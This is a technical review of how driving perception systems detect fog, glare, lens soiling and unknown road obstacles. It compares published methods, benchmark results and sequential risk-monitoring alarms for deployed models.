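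Synthetic fog can severely degrade detection. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) added artificial fog to street scenes with pasted objects and tested PEBAL, then a leading method. PEBAL's AP fell from 92.1% to 1.6%, and its AUROC fell to 48.4%, slightly worse than guessing.

Newer methods may be more robust. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested PEBAL and RPL on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night with unknown objects painted in. PEBAL's average precision was 20.7% and RPL's was 77.8%. The small declines in ClimaOoD are therefore plausible for recent methods, although its images probably leave out some of the hardest cases.

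### Whether fog becomes easier to detect as it does more harm

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) tested whether an OOD detector misses mild fog that harms the model. The study added fog of three strengths to Cityscapes images. Fog strength is measured by β, the attenuation per metre, and the three levels correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres under the 5% contrast rule.

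To detect the fog, they averaged a segmentation network's features over each image and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the averages from the training images. An image is suspicious if its averaged features have low density under this mixture. The foggy images are the positive class for FPR95.

They measured harm with two segmentation networks, the convolutional U3HS and the vision transformer P2F. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the overlap measure from the runway test, calculated between the predicted and true regions of each class and averaged over the classes.

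| Fog, β | FPR95 | AUROC | mIoU, P2F | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 84.3 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 44.8 | 87.2 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Light fog is hard to detect but apparently degrades segmentation only slightly. The study gives no mIoU for clear images in this comparison, but if the trend between the two lighter fog levels extended down to clear images, the lightest fog would lower mIoU by about 2 to 3 points. The heaviest fog lowers mIoU by another 7 points and is easy to detect. For average segmentation quality, these results count against the claim that harmful near shifts in appearance go undetected.

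Schmidt and colleagues report correlations between detection and segmentation quality with absolute values above 90%. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three fog levels. The correlations may also show only that thicker fog affects both measures, just as severe weather affected both SelfOracle's alarms and the car's crashes. Other corruptions may behave differently. On the runway images, for example, the input monitor missed most of the errors caused by frosted blur.

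Average segmentation quality can also stay high when a network gets worse at finding small obstacles. Schmidt and colleagues therefore added the same fog to Lost and Found and measured how well each network found the hazards. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting the fog itself from U3HS's features.

| Fog, β | AP, U3HS | FPR95, U3HS | AP, P2F | FPR95, P2F | Fog detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
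| None | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 | 60.5 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 | 70.3 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 88.2 |

P2F still performs well, and its AP even rises by 3 points in the heaviest fog. This may be because fog fades the distant background, which removes some false alarms there.

U3HS gives the opposite result. The lightest fog raises its FPR95 from 26.1% to 45.4%, more than either of the thicker fogs does, yet it is the hardest fog to detect from the network's features. A system that relied on U3HS to find lost cargo could therefore become much less reliable without raising a fog alarm. Whether harmful light fog goes undetected depends on the network and the task, so the reassuring result for segmentation doesn't apply to every search for obstacles.

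U3HS's pixel uncertainty scores do not reliably rise in fog or other poor conditions. When Schmidt and colleagues averaged the scores over each image, the average separated foggy Cityscapes images from clear ones with an AUROC of only 50.2%. On ACDC, which contains real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the AUROC was 29.5%, meaning that average uncertainty was usually lower than on ordinary Cityscapes images.

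### Glare, raindrops and real bad weather

Evidence on glare comes mainly from the 2024 BRAVO challenge, a competition for segmentation models. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. They assembled six groups of images:

- ACDC's real photographs of bad weather and darkness
- 308 Cityscapes images with artificial light flares
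- 500 Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops on the lens
- 329 Cityscapes images with random backgrounds
- Real photographs with unknown objects, from the SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) collection
- 656 Cityscapes images with artificial unknown objects

Only the last two groups test whether a model finds unknown objects. The others test how accurately it labels pixels and whether its confidence is lower where it makes mistakes. Because BRAVO tests these skills separately from finding unknown objects, it doesn't directly show how well a model finds lost cargo in glare.

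Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) won the contest for models trained only on Cityscapes and report the results in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. Each score in the table is a harmonic mean of several measures, which gives most weight to the weakest. A perfect score is 100. A decoder is the part of the network that turns image features into pixel labels.

| Model | Real weather | Flare | Raindrops | Changed background | Real unknown objects | Artificial unknown objects |
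|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (large DINOv2, simple decoder) | 67.3 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 71.0 | 89.9 | 76.7 |
| "Model selection", by another team | 66.6 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 58.9 |
| Giant DINOv2, Mask2Former decoder | 49.1 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 40.9 | 94.4 | 64.3 |
| Small DINOv2, simple decoder | 66.9 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 68.6 |
| Small DeiT III, simple decoder | 58.8 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 50.1 | 58.5 |
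| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | 45.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 39.1 | 60.5 | 41.7 |

Real weather was harder than artificial flare for 17 of the 18 models that Kerssies and colleagues list. The comparison is not quite fair, because the flare images are altered Cityscapes scenes, like the ones the models trained on, while the real-weather images, from ACDC, also show new places.

The flare scores may also overstate performance. Vu and colleagues leave out the pixels under the brightest part of each flare because nobody could label them with certainty. This is sensible for judging accuracy, but it excludes the area where a driver would worry most about a hidden obstacle.

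How well a submission found real unknown objects was almost unrelated to how reliable its confidence was in fog (a correlation of −0.03), in rain (−0.04) or under flare (0.11). The correlation was somewhat higher at night, at 0.37. Scores in fog and under flare were strongly correlated with each other (0.92). A model's results on unknown objects in good conditions are therefore almost no help in judging whether to trust its confidence in fog.

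The giant DINOv2 with a Mask2Former decoder, which predicts whole regions and then their classes, was the best model at finding real unknown objects and had the highest mIoU. But its confidence did not identify its errors well, so it scored only 49.1 in real weather.

Pretraining on a large and varied image collection helped with unknown objects and, to a lesser extent, bad weather, but not with flare. The small DINOv2 and DeiT III models are about the same size and use the same decoder, but DeiT III was pretrained only on ImageNet before training on Cityscapes. DINOv2 scored 33 points higher on real unknown objects and 8 points higher in real weather, but slightly lower under flare.

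### Adapting the model to each image

Gao, Yan and He designed ATTA to correct for the weather while the model runs, without labels or examples of fog. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer using the average and spread measured during training. Fog changes these values, so the rescaling no longer suits the image, even on ordinary road and buildings.

ATTA compares the averages and spreads in the new image with those from training and converts the total difference into a probability P that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain. It then mixes the two averages:

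μ = P × μ_image + (1 − P) × μ_training

It mixes the variances in the same way. If a layer's average was 10 in training and is 4 in a foggy image, P = 0.9 gives a corrected average of 4.6. For a clear image with P near 0, the network hardly changes.

Next, ATTA fits two Gaussian distributions to the image's pixel scores and treats the higher-scoring group as unknown objects. It selects the pixels that clearly belong to one group or the other and adjusts the network's final layers to make predictions on those pixels more confident. It resets the network before the next image.

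Gao, Yan and He tested this on street scenes with objects pasted in, randomly adding fog, colour changes and blur. They compared ATTA with two standard adaptation methods: TBN, which always uses the new image's own statistics, and Tent, which also makes the network more confident about known classes.

| Method | AP, original | AP, corrupted | FPR95, original | FPR95, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
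| PEBAL alone | 92.1 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 97.2 |
| PEBAL with TBN | 86.5 | 82.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| PEBAL with Tent | 82.4 | 81.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 93.6 | 87.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

TBN and Tent fix most of the damage from corruption but make PEBAL worse on the original images. ATTA avoids this trade-off. In fog alone, it raised PEBAL's average precision from 1.6% to 80.0%. Blur and colour changes had harmed PEBAL much less, so there was less performance to recover.

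Gao, Yan and He chose ATTA's settings using the corrupted images, so the results on those images exaggerate how well the settings would suit new conditions. They kept the settings fixed for the other tests, which makes the gains on real photographs more convincing. On RoadObstacle21, which includes changes in lighting and weather, ATTA raised PEBAL's AP from 5.0% to 76.5%. On Road Anomaly, a collection of unusual road scenes from the web, it raised AP from 45.1% to 59.1%, and the change to normalization accounted for most of that gain.

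ATTA helps weaker OOD detectors less. On Road Anomaly, it raised the AP of the maximum-logit score only from 19.0% to 24.0%. It also increased processing time on the test hardware from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds per image and nearly tripled peak memory. Its normalization step needs batch normalization, which most vision transformers don't use, so it wouldn't work unchanged on a model like DINOv2.

### Training on both changes together

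Engineers can instead train the model to handle both bad weather and unknown objects. Gao, Li and colleagues found that training for only one could make the other problem worse. Training with blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered images slightly improved segmentation in bad weather, but it lowered the anomaly scores of unknown objects, so the model overlooked more of them.

To teach the detector to tell unknown objects from changes in weather or lighting, the researchers pasted the outline of an unknown object into a label map. An image generator then drew the whole scene from the map and a prompt specifying the weather and time of day, so each new image combined an unknown object with a changed appearance. The researchers discarded images where the generator left out the object or drew a known one instead.

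Their training rule compares scores between pixels and raises those of unknown objects above those of known objects, including known objects in changed weather. It also discourages a known object from getting a much higher score in the altered image than in the original. They first trained only the function that computes the score, then trained the network's features as well.

The table shows results on ACDC photographs with unknown objects painted in. All the models use the same kind of segmentation network, DeepLabv3+.

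| Training | AP | FPR95 | mIoU on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 |
| Altered images only | 2.1 | 72.8 | 48.6 |
| RPL | 77.8 | 1.2 | 46.4 |
| Altered images and separate unknown objects | 80.7 | 1.3 | 46.8 |
| Both changes generated together | 82.4 | 1.0 | 54.1 |

The new training improves AP by less than 5 points over RPL, but it improves segmentation of the known classes by almost 8. The gains vary with the conditions. In fog, AP rose only from 88.3% to 89.7%, and mIoU fell from 71.2% to 69.1%. At night, mIoU rose substantially, from 24.4% to 35.4%, but the model still segments the scene poorly.

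A generator drew the unknown objects in this test, so a network trained on generated objects may partly recognise traces of the generator. Road Anomaly provides a check because it contains real photographs. The method reached an AP of 74.6% there, compared with 71.6% for RPL. With a Mask2Former network, it reached 90.2%, compared with 79.7% for Mask2Anomaly. Gao, Li and colleagues note that the method is weaker on classes that the generator draws badly.

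### Later datasets and object detectors

Liu and colleagues also trained detectors on ClimaOoD's synthetic scenes. With training sets of equal size, RPL's AP on RoadAnomaly21 was 88.5% with older synthetic images, 89.8% with ClimaOoD's clear city streets and 91.1% with all its scenes and weather. The full set also added tunnels, highways and other places, so the benefit of weather alone is unclear. RbA's AP on RoadObstacle21, however, fell slightly, from 98.4% to 98.0%.

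Ilyas and colleagues extended training with generated objects to object detectors. They painted unusual objects into street photographs and taught the detector to draw boxes around them as an additional class. In one test, the detector found 474 of 557 real road obstacles, compared with 142 without this training, but it also drew 471 false boxes, up from 144. They did not measure how these numbers change in fog or darkness.

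*DriveOSS* (2026) provides a newer test with both camera images and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar could help find an obstacle that a camera can't see at night, but it also has problems in bad weather. In the dataset's rainy scenes, visibly fewer pulses return from the road surface.

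## Detectors built to recognise bad weather and dirty lenses

An operator may want to know when there is fog or when mud is covering a lens, regardless of the scene. General OOD detectors are poor at recognising these conditions because they also react to new scenes. They can flag a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar street and miss a blurred photograph of a familiar one. Engineers can instead train a monitor on degraded images.

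In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for object detectors. They argue that a detector's own confidence is an unsafe signal, because the detector may find nothing in a badly degraded image, just as it would in an image of an empty street.

### How the monitor learns to recognise degradation

The monitor is a small network attached to an object detector such as YOLOv10. It combines features from several of the detector's layers, because noise and blur affect the early layers most, while severe damage also affects the later ones. It outputs a vector scaled to length 1, so each image becomes a point on a sphere.

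For training, Becker and colleagues draw a random sequence of degradations, such as blur, then noise, then compression, and apply it to two different photographs. The network learns to place these two images close together and far from images with other sequences. For a pair a and b, it minimises

−log [ exp(cos(a, b)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(a, k)/τ) ]

Here cos measures how closely the directions of two points agree, k runs over b and the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates close points from distant ones. The two photographs have only their damage in common, so the network has to ignore their content. The researchers also crop the centre of each degraded image and enlarge it. This loses detail, and they treat the result as a different kind of damage, which teaches the network to notice small losses of quality.

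Finally, they average the points of clean photographs to get a reference point μ. The score of an image at point z is S = 1 − z·μ, which is 0 when z and μ point in the same direction. A point 20 degrees from the reference scores 0.06, and one 60 degrees away scores 0.5. The monitor adds about 0.7 milliseconds to the 4.9 that YOLOv10 takes per image.

The object detector stays unchanged, because training it to notice blur conflicts with training it to cope with blur. When Becker and colleagues retrained an object detector's features only to recognise degradation, its accuracy fell substantially.

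The resulting space separates types of damage better than degrees of it. In a plot of heavily corrupted images, each type forms its own cluster, although the training used no labels. But the strength of the damage is drawn separately for each image in a training pair, so the network learns to place light and heavy blur close together. The average distance from the reference point rose at every severity step for 17 of the 24 types of degradation used in training, but for only 5 of the 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C and its extra set.

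### Results on artificial corruptions

Becker and colleagues trained the monitor on COCO photographs and tested it on COCO images with a mix of corruptions. The table gives AUROC in per cent for telling degraded images from clean ones. BRISQUE is an older image-quality score calculated from pixels, and ARNIQA is a newer network for judging image quality.

| Monitor | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
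|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an object detector (RetinaNet) | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Normalizing flow on early features | 49.7 | 55.1 | 73.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Activation histograms | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| BRISQUE | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| ARNIQA features | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| YOLOv10 features, no training on degradation | 63.6 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 85.4 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
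| Degradation manifold | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

At the mildest severity, most of the gain comes simply from training on degraded images. An ordinary classifier with the same features and training images beats the untrained features by 22 points. The new method adds 3 more points at this severity and 7 at the highest. BRISQUE also beats the general OOD scores on mild damage, although it uses no neural network.

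With a threshold that accepts 95% of clean photographs, the monitor also accepts 26% of degraded images at severity 1 and 9% at severity 5. The nearest-neighbour score accepts 83% at severity 1. These degraded images all count as misses, whether or not the object detector still works well on them.

These averages combine very different results. AUROC is 98.7% for the mildest fog but only about 55% for the mildest brightening and for light spatter, which imitates splashes on the lens. Although the training included changes in brightness, AUROC for darkening stays near 50% at the first four severities and then jumps to 98.1%.

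The monitor works on new scenes. On KITTI, a set of street photographs, its AUROC was 94.2% at the mildest severity without retraining. When Becker and colleagues pooled COCO with other datasets, the monitor still responded similarly to clean images from the different sources. However, they warn that a new camera may need a new threshold.

### Real fog, rain and snow

Becker and colleagues compared real photographs of clear and bad weather from three driving datasets: Seeing Through Fog, BDD100K and DSERT-RoLL. They trained a second version of the monitor with the artificial weather effects from ImageNet-C. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

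| Dataset | Weather | Without weather effects in training | With weather effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| | Heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| | Heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K | Heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| | Heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| | Light snow | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| | Heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| | Light rain | 60.3 | 77.6 |

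Artificial weather helps in every case, although the simulated fog and snow are crude. Real weather is still harder to recognise than most severe artificial corruptions.

The main comparison leaves out light weather because Becker and colleagues consider its boundary with normal conditions ambiguous. They report light snow and light rain only in a supplement, and give no result for light fog. They also removed photographs from two datasets by hand if the rain was hard to see, such as those showing only a wet road. The scores for heavy weather therefore come from images in which a person would recognise the weather at once, though a car also has to deal with less obvious conditions.

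In the supplement, the monitor without weather training could not tell light snow from clear conditions. Weather training added 30 points for light snow, 10 for heavy snow, and about 17 for both light and heavy rain, which is difficult at either strength. These figures don't support Becker and colleagues' claim that weather training helps less in light weather than in heavy weather.

Running the object detector on the light-weather photographs and counting its mistakes would show whether the light snow that the monitor overlooks is harmless, but Becker and colleagues did not do this for any of the real weather. Mild weather can matter, since one segmentation network became much worse at finding lost cargo in fog that was hard to detect.

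Becker and colleagues compared the monitor's score with the object detector's accuracy on artificial degradations. Across 120 combinations of type and severity, degradations that were easier to recognise generally reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, because many degradations are almost perfectly recognisable but differ widely in how much they reduce accuracy. They therefore describe the score as a warning about image quality rather than a prediction of failure.

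### Which weather does the most harm

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the harm directly by training five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and testing them on ACDC's photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored each model by its average precision (AP), averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, and counted a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by more than half. The last four columns show how much of its clear-weather score each model lost.

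| Object detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Performance drops by far the most at night and hardly at all in fog. The size of the night drop is uncertain, though, because the average gives each class equal weight and the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. Averaged over cars and people only, YOLO11m's performance drops by 27% at night, 14% in rain, 5% in fog and 4% in snow.

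The clear images come from a different dataset, so the comparison also reflects changes in place and camera, not just weather. Three of the models scored higher in fog than on clear days, which Mahin and colleagues count as zero loss. Fog is unlikely to make cars easier to find, so the foggy scenes may be easier in other ways, which could hide some of the harm fog does.

Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, keeps the largest share of its clear-weather score, but YOLO11m scores higher in all four conditions and is therefore a better choice for bad weather. DETR, a transformer, loses the most, but its clear-weather score was already so low that its training settings probably didn't suit it.

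An alarm based only on the weather would make several kinds of error. In fog like ACDC's, most of its alarms would interrupt an object detector that was working about as well as usual. In snow, YOLO11m detects cars as well as it does on a clear day but loses 58% of its AP on buses, and a single snow alarm can't reflect both. In rain, the right response depends on the model, because DETR loses almost twice as large a share of its score as Faster R-CNN does.

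How easily a monitor recognises a condition is also a poor guide to how much harm the condition does. On DSERT-RoLL, the degradation monitor recognised dense fog best and rain worst, while rain did much more harm than fog in Mahin and colleagues' test. The fog on DSERT-RoLL may be thicker, so the two results don't contradict each other. Becker and colleagues did not test the monitor on real night images, but its weak response to darkening is a concern because night does the most harm.

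The object detector's confidence doesn't solve this problem either. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the confidence of the boxes and the share that are correct. It stayed below 0.03 for the three YOLO models in every condition. But it doesn't count missed objects, and the share of people that YOLO11m detected fell from 55% to 36% at night.

### Missed warnings on the road

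Tesla cars already use a system that is meant to detect when the camera view is too poor for the driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), and warn the driver. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that Tesla introduced this "degradation detection system" as part of its switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone, which began in 2021.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, fails to detect poor visibility and alert the driver in an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. It opened the case in October 2024 and lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* cites a Reuters report that FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert before a crash. In several crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle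 ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the incidents.

The investigation is still open. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. Crash reports can reveal dangerous misses, but not how often the system warns in time or raises needless alarms, so they can't show how good it is overall.

### Dirt and water on the lens

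Mud and water on a lens can spoil an image as badly as fog, but the car can remove them. Parking and all-round-vision cameras are especially exposed because they sit outside the car rather than behind the windscreen. Researchers at the car-parts supplier Valeo call this dirt soiling and defined the task of detecting it.

In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) divide lens soiling into two classes. Soiling is opaque if nobody could tell what is behind it, and transparent if the scene is blurred or distorted but its colours still show through. Water can belong to either class. The researchers collected 76,448 images from cameras on four sides of a car and trained a small network to recognise each class.

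The network labelled 29,333 of 29,354 clean images correctly, but these probably include images it was trained on, because the training and test sets together contain exactly 29,354 clean images. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of only 58% and a false-alarm rate of 14% for the best training method, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

When trained only on images from the front and rear cameras, the network also labelled 30% of all clean images as soiled. It made hardly any such errors on the front and rear cameras, so it must have mislabelled about 60% of clean images from the side cameras. A monitor built for one kind of degradation can therefore raise false alarms when something else changes, such as the camera's viewpoint.

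*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) released 5,000 of the images as the first public soiling dataset. Its baseline network reached 84.5% on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true classes.

### Measuring how much of the image is dirty

A cleaning system needs information on where the dirt is and how much there is. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) divides each image into a four-by-four grid of tiles and estimates the fraction of each tile's pixels that falls into each of four classes: clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque.

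Estimating the coverage of each class avoids an error that occurs when a network outputs only the most common class. A tile that is 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque would be labelled "clean", although more than half of it is dirty. The coverage estimates were typically wrong by about 10 percentage points.

Das and colleagues also report that the network correctly identified the main class of 91% of clean tiles, 89% of opaque ones, 70% of semi-transparent ones and 58% of transparent ones. Most confusion was between the two intermediate classes, which human annotators also found hard to separate. The network labelled fewer than 1% of dirty tiles as clean, but 9% of clean tiles as dirty. It often classified clouds and sun glare as opaque dirt.

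A third of the tiles in this test were dirty, far more than on an ordinary drive. If only 1% were dirty and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten flagged tiles would be clean. Earlier systems reduced such false alarms by cleaning the lens only when most tiles looked dirty, but they would ignore a single patch of mud over an important part of the view.

### Why a soiling alarm can start the cleaning

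A general OOD alarm does not identify the cause, which might be fog, an unknown object or a dirty lens. Spraying water helps only with a dirty lens. A soiling alarm identifies which camera is dirty, so the car can clean it. The system Uřičář and colleagues describe sprays warm water, and some versions then blow the lens dry. False alarms waste this water and empty the tank.

The car may also be able to keep using the clean parts of an image and lower its confidence in the rest. But a neural network combines information from across the image, so dirt in one corner may affect its output in another.

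Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, point out that mud on a lens usually stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it. A monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting until a patch has stayed still for several frames before reporting dirt. Clouds and glare move more as the car turns, although a distant cloud may hardly move on a straight road.

The same researchers added artificial dirt to street photographs, which reduced a segmentation network's mean overlap with the correct regions from 56.6% to 34.8%. Training on dirty images raised the overlap on such images to 48.2% but lowered it on clean images to 52.1%. Part of the improvement came from predicting what was behind the dirt, which is a weak basis for deciding whether the road is clear.

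Artificial dirt was more clearly useful for training a soiling monitor. Accuracy on real images rose from 74.0% with 8,000 real training images to 91.7% when the researchers added 8,000 generated ones. Training on generated images alone gave 47.4%.

### Recent work on soiling and camera faults

In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that the public WoodScape dataset splits runs of seven or eight nearly identical frames between its training and test sets, so a network can do well by memorising scenes. They also found obvious labelling errors in 685 of the 5,000 images, ambiguous labels in another 519 and inconsistent use of the classes in about 1,375.

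Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together and trained networks to label every pixel. The best network reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. They warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Valeo used its much larger private dataset for TiledSoilingNet. The 94.0% is also measured over pixels, while the 87.4% is measured over large tiles.

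*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) addresses the lack of varied data by adding artificial dirt, water blur, soiling patterns and scratches to an existing driving dataset. It includes light, moderate and heavy versions of the dirt, so researchers can test whether a monitor detects it before it covers much of the view. Scratches are useful to include because they may look like dirt but no cleaning system can remove them.

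Dirt is one of many camera faults. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort sensor faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They argue that most fault-diagnosis models learn from datasets dominated by bad weather, in which hardware and software faults are under-represented. A monitor trained on such data might recognise snow but not dead pixels or an error in the camera's image processing.

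Possenti and colleagues' free toolkit has 94 routines, 41 of them for cameras, that add faults to recorded data at four severities. It can limit a fault to a run of frames, and it records the fault's cause, its severity and the affected part of the sensor. This would let researchers test whether a monitor selects the right response, such as cleaning a lens or switching to another sensor. Possenti and colleagues illustrate the faults on real driving data but don't use them to compare monitors.

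## Alarms that wait for evidence of more errors

A monitor that recognises fog or a dirty lens doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes because of it. If engineers can check some of the model's answers while it is in use, they can test this directly and raise an alarm only once errors have clearly become more frequent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) introduced a way to do this that limits false alarms however long the monitoring lasts.

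### The rule

Nobody knows the model's exact error rate, either in normal conditions or in use, so the method compares two cautious estimates. Before deployment, engineers test the model on labelled images from normal conditions and calculate an upper bound U on its error rate. During use, they calculate a lower bound L_t from the first t answers they have checked. They raise an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

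Here ε is the tolerance, the increase in the error rate that engineers will accept, such as 5 percentage points. The test does not depend on how the images look. If fog changes every pixel but raises the error rate by only 2 points, the rule should not trigger an alarm.

An alarm is false in this method if the average error rate since monitoring began has never exceeded the original rate by more than ε. The method guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit that the engineers choose. The guarantee doesn't cover misses, so if no alarm has been raised, the model may still be working well enough, or the engineers may not have checked enough answers yet.

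### Why the guarantee survives constant watching

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one check at a time fixed in advance. If engineers recalculate it after every image, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and sooner or later random variation will trigger one. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary bound with a 10% error limit stayed within that limit when checked once, but soon exceeded it when checked after every observation.

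These alarms use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. One way to build it treats the test as a betting game. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 clear images wrong, for example, its measured error rate is 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, adds about 4 points to give an upper bound with 95% confidence. A tolerance of 5 more points brings the limit on the error rate to 19%.

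The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.81 after each wrong answer and by 0.81 after each correct one, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

| Answers checked | Wrong | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 (20%) | 0.2 | No |
| 30 | 9 (30%) | 2.5 | No |
| 30 | 12 (40%) | 28 | Yes |
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 21 | Yes |

If the true error rate is exactly 19%, the average multiplier is 0.19 × 1.81 + 0.81 × 0.81 = 1, so the game is fair. The score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at 20 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Lower error rates make reaching 20 less likely. Adding the 5% chance that the clear-weather bound was wrong gives a total false-alarm limit of 10%, however long the monitor runs. SelfOracle's threshold, by comparison, allows a fixed share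 of normal frames to exceed it, so its false alarms add up over a long drive.

In the same example, the alarm goes off sooner when the error rate is higher. It takes about 27 answers at an error rate of 40% and about 100 at 30%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), a later study of the same problem, found that the expected delay depends inversely on the increase in the model's error.

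Practical versions adjust the bet sizes as they run. For error rates that change during use, as they would in thickening fog, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different type of confidence sequence that tracks the average error rate so far.

### Fog that did not trigger the alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the rule on CIFAR-10 photographs with three strengths of fog. Their classifier gave a set of possible labels for each image, and they counted an error when the set left out the correct one. They tuned the sets so that the error rate on clear images was at most 10%, and they tolerated a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate. Only the strongest fog consistently raised an alarm.

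Fog did less harm when the prediction sets were tuned to leave out the correct label at most 5% of the time, although the strongest fog still raised the alarm. This tuning made the sets larger, which makes each answer less useful. Whether fog is harmful therefore depends on what engineers require of the model as well as on the fog.

How bad an altered image looks can be a misleading guide to how many errors it causes. In a test on handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image was the only alteration tested that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 points. People would probably notice this change least, while blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag across it looks much worse.

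### Replacing most of the labels

Checking answers is expensive because somebody has to supply the correct ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the need for true labels by letting a second model label most of the images. These synthetic labels may be wrong, so the method uses a few true labels to correct for their bias:

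estimated error = synthetic error on unlabelled images + (true error − synthetic error) on labelled images

Synthetic error is the share of images on which the monitored model disagrees with the second model. Suppose this share is 20% on the unlabelled images and 18% on the labelled images, but the monitored model is actually wrong on 24% of the labelled images. The synthetic labels understate the error by 6 points, so adding 6 points to the 20% gives a corrected estimate of 26% for the unlabelled images.

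The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy because its labels usually match the true ones, so the term in brackets is zero for most images. With a poor one, this term varies more and the estimate can fall below zero or rise above one, so the method needs wider bounds. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore multiply both synthetic terms by a weight, which they recalculate from the last 60 steps. A weight of zero gives the original method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. When the second model was inaccurate, this adjustable version took about as long as the original method, while a version with a fixed weight could be slower.

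The test of the method on CIFAR-10-C gradually added Gaussian noise, up to severity 2. Each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The test allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a generous tolerance.

| Source of the synthetic labels | Measure of error | Alarm with synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, much deeper network | Right or wrong | About step 760 | About step 800 |
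| The monitored model itself | Squared error of its probabilities | About step 760 | About step 790 |

With the separate network, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. Synthetic labels therefore shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160, a modest gain for 15 extra images per step. A stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen both delays.

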